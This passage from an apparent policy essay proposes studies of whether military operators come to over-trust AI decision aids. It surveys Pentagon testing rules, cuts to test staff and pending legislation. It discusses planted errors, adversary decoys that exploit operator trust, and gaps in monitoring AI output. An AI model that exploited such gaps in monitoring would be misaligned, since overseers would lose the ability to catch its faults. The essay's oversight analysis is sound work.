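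Some findings would have to stay secret. An enemy who learned that operators accept 40 per cent of false launchers in snow would know when to use decoys. But an armed force could publish the study's design before the study starts, and later say whether operators came to accept more or fewer planted errors, without naming the sensor or the weather. Publishing the design early would make it harder to hide a bad result, since outsiders might otherwise never learn that the study had taken place. The watchdog group POGO says the annual reports of the Pentagon's test office have become far less accessible to the public.

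The company that sells the aid and the office that buys it both have an interest in favourable results, so neither should choose the planted errors or analyse the data. The developers should not see the errors in advance either, because they could adjust the next version to make those errors stand out.

### What the rules require and who could do the testing

The US Department of Defense already requires parts of such a study in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems. Testers must plan how to evaluate the human-machine team and assess whether users can predict the system's actions and react when it does something unexpected. They must also keep evaluating a system in service, including after updates, and withhold some test data from its developers. The manual does not require them to follow the same operators over time or to test them without the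 system. It also does not apply to generative AI, so it excludes chatbots like the one involved in the false report about the Chinese ship.

Officials may also be able to set these rules aside. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe how the January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. They support faster adoption but argue that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

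NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 set the goal of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, and Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, that November. An allied army just starting to introduce these aids may be the best place for the study, because it still has staffs that have never used one.

The natural organiser in the United States would be the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office, but it has lost much of its staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the test office's authorised civilian posts, which add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the number before the cuts as 126.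 The cuts eliminated the directorate for emerging technologies. In early 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new weapons.

Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, some outside their expertise. A stopped contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

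The office responsible for the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy is also understaffed. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*), and the department then reported 378 uses of AI (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*). GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one use each, and respondents in three cases were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output (EconoTimes 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). Without such monitoring, researchers would have trouble telling whether the operators or the software had changed.

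The operators' time would be a smaller obstacle. Five one-day rounds for 140 people would take 700 working days, or roughly three years of one person's time. Building the scenarios, running the simulator and judging the results would probably cost more.

Congress ordered some related work in the 2026 defence act, which requires a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team closes by 2030 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025)). These provisions focus on the models, so a system could pass such an assessment while its users gradually stopped checking it.

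A U.S. Senate bill, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), comes closer. By August 2027, it would require the Secretary of Defense to start assessing how AI affects the skills and readiness of military personnel. Nearly all American staffs may have worked with such an aid by then, so an assessment that begins with unaided tests would be more useful the sooner it starts.
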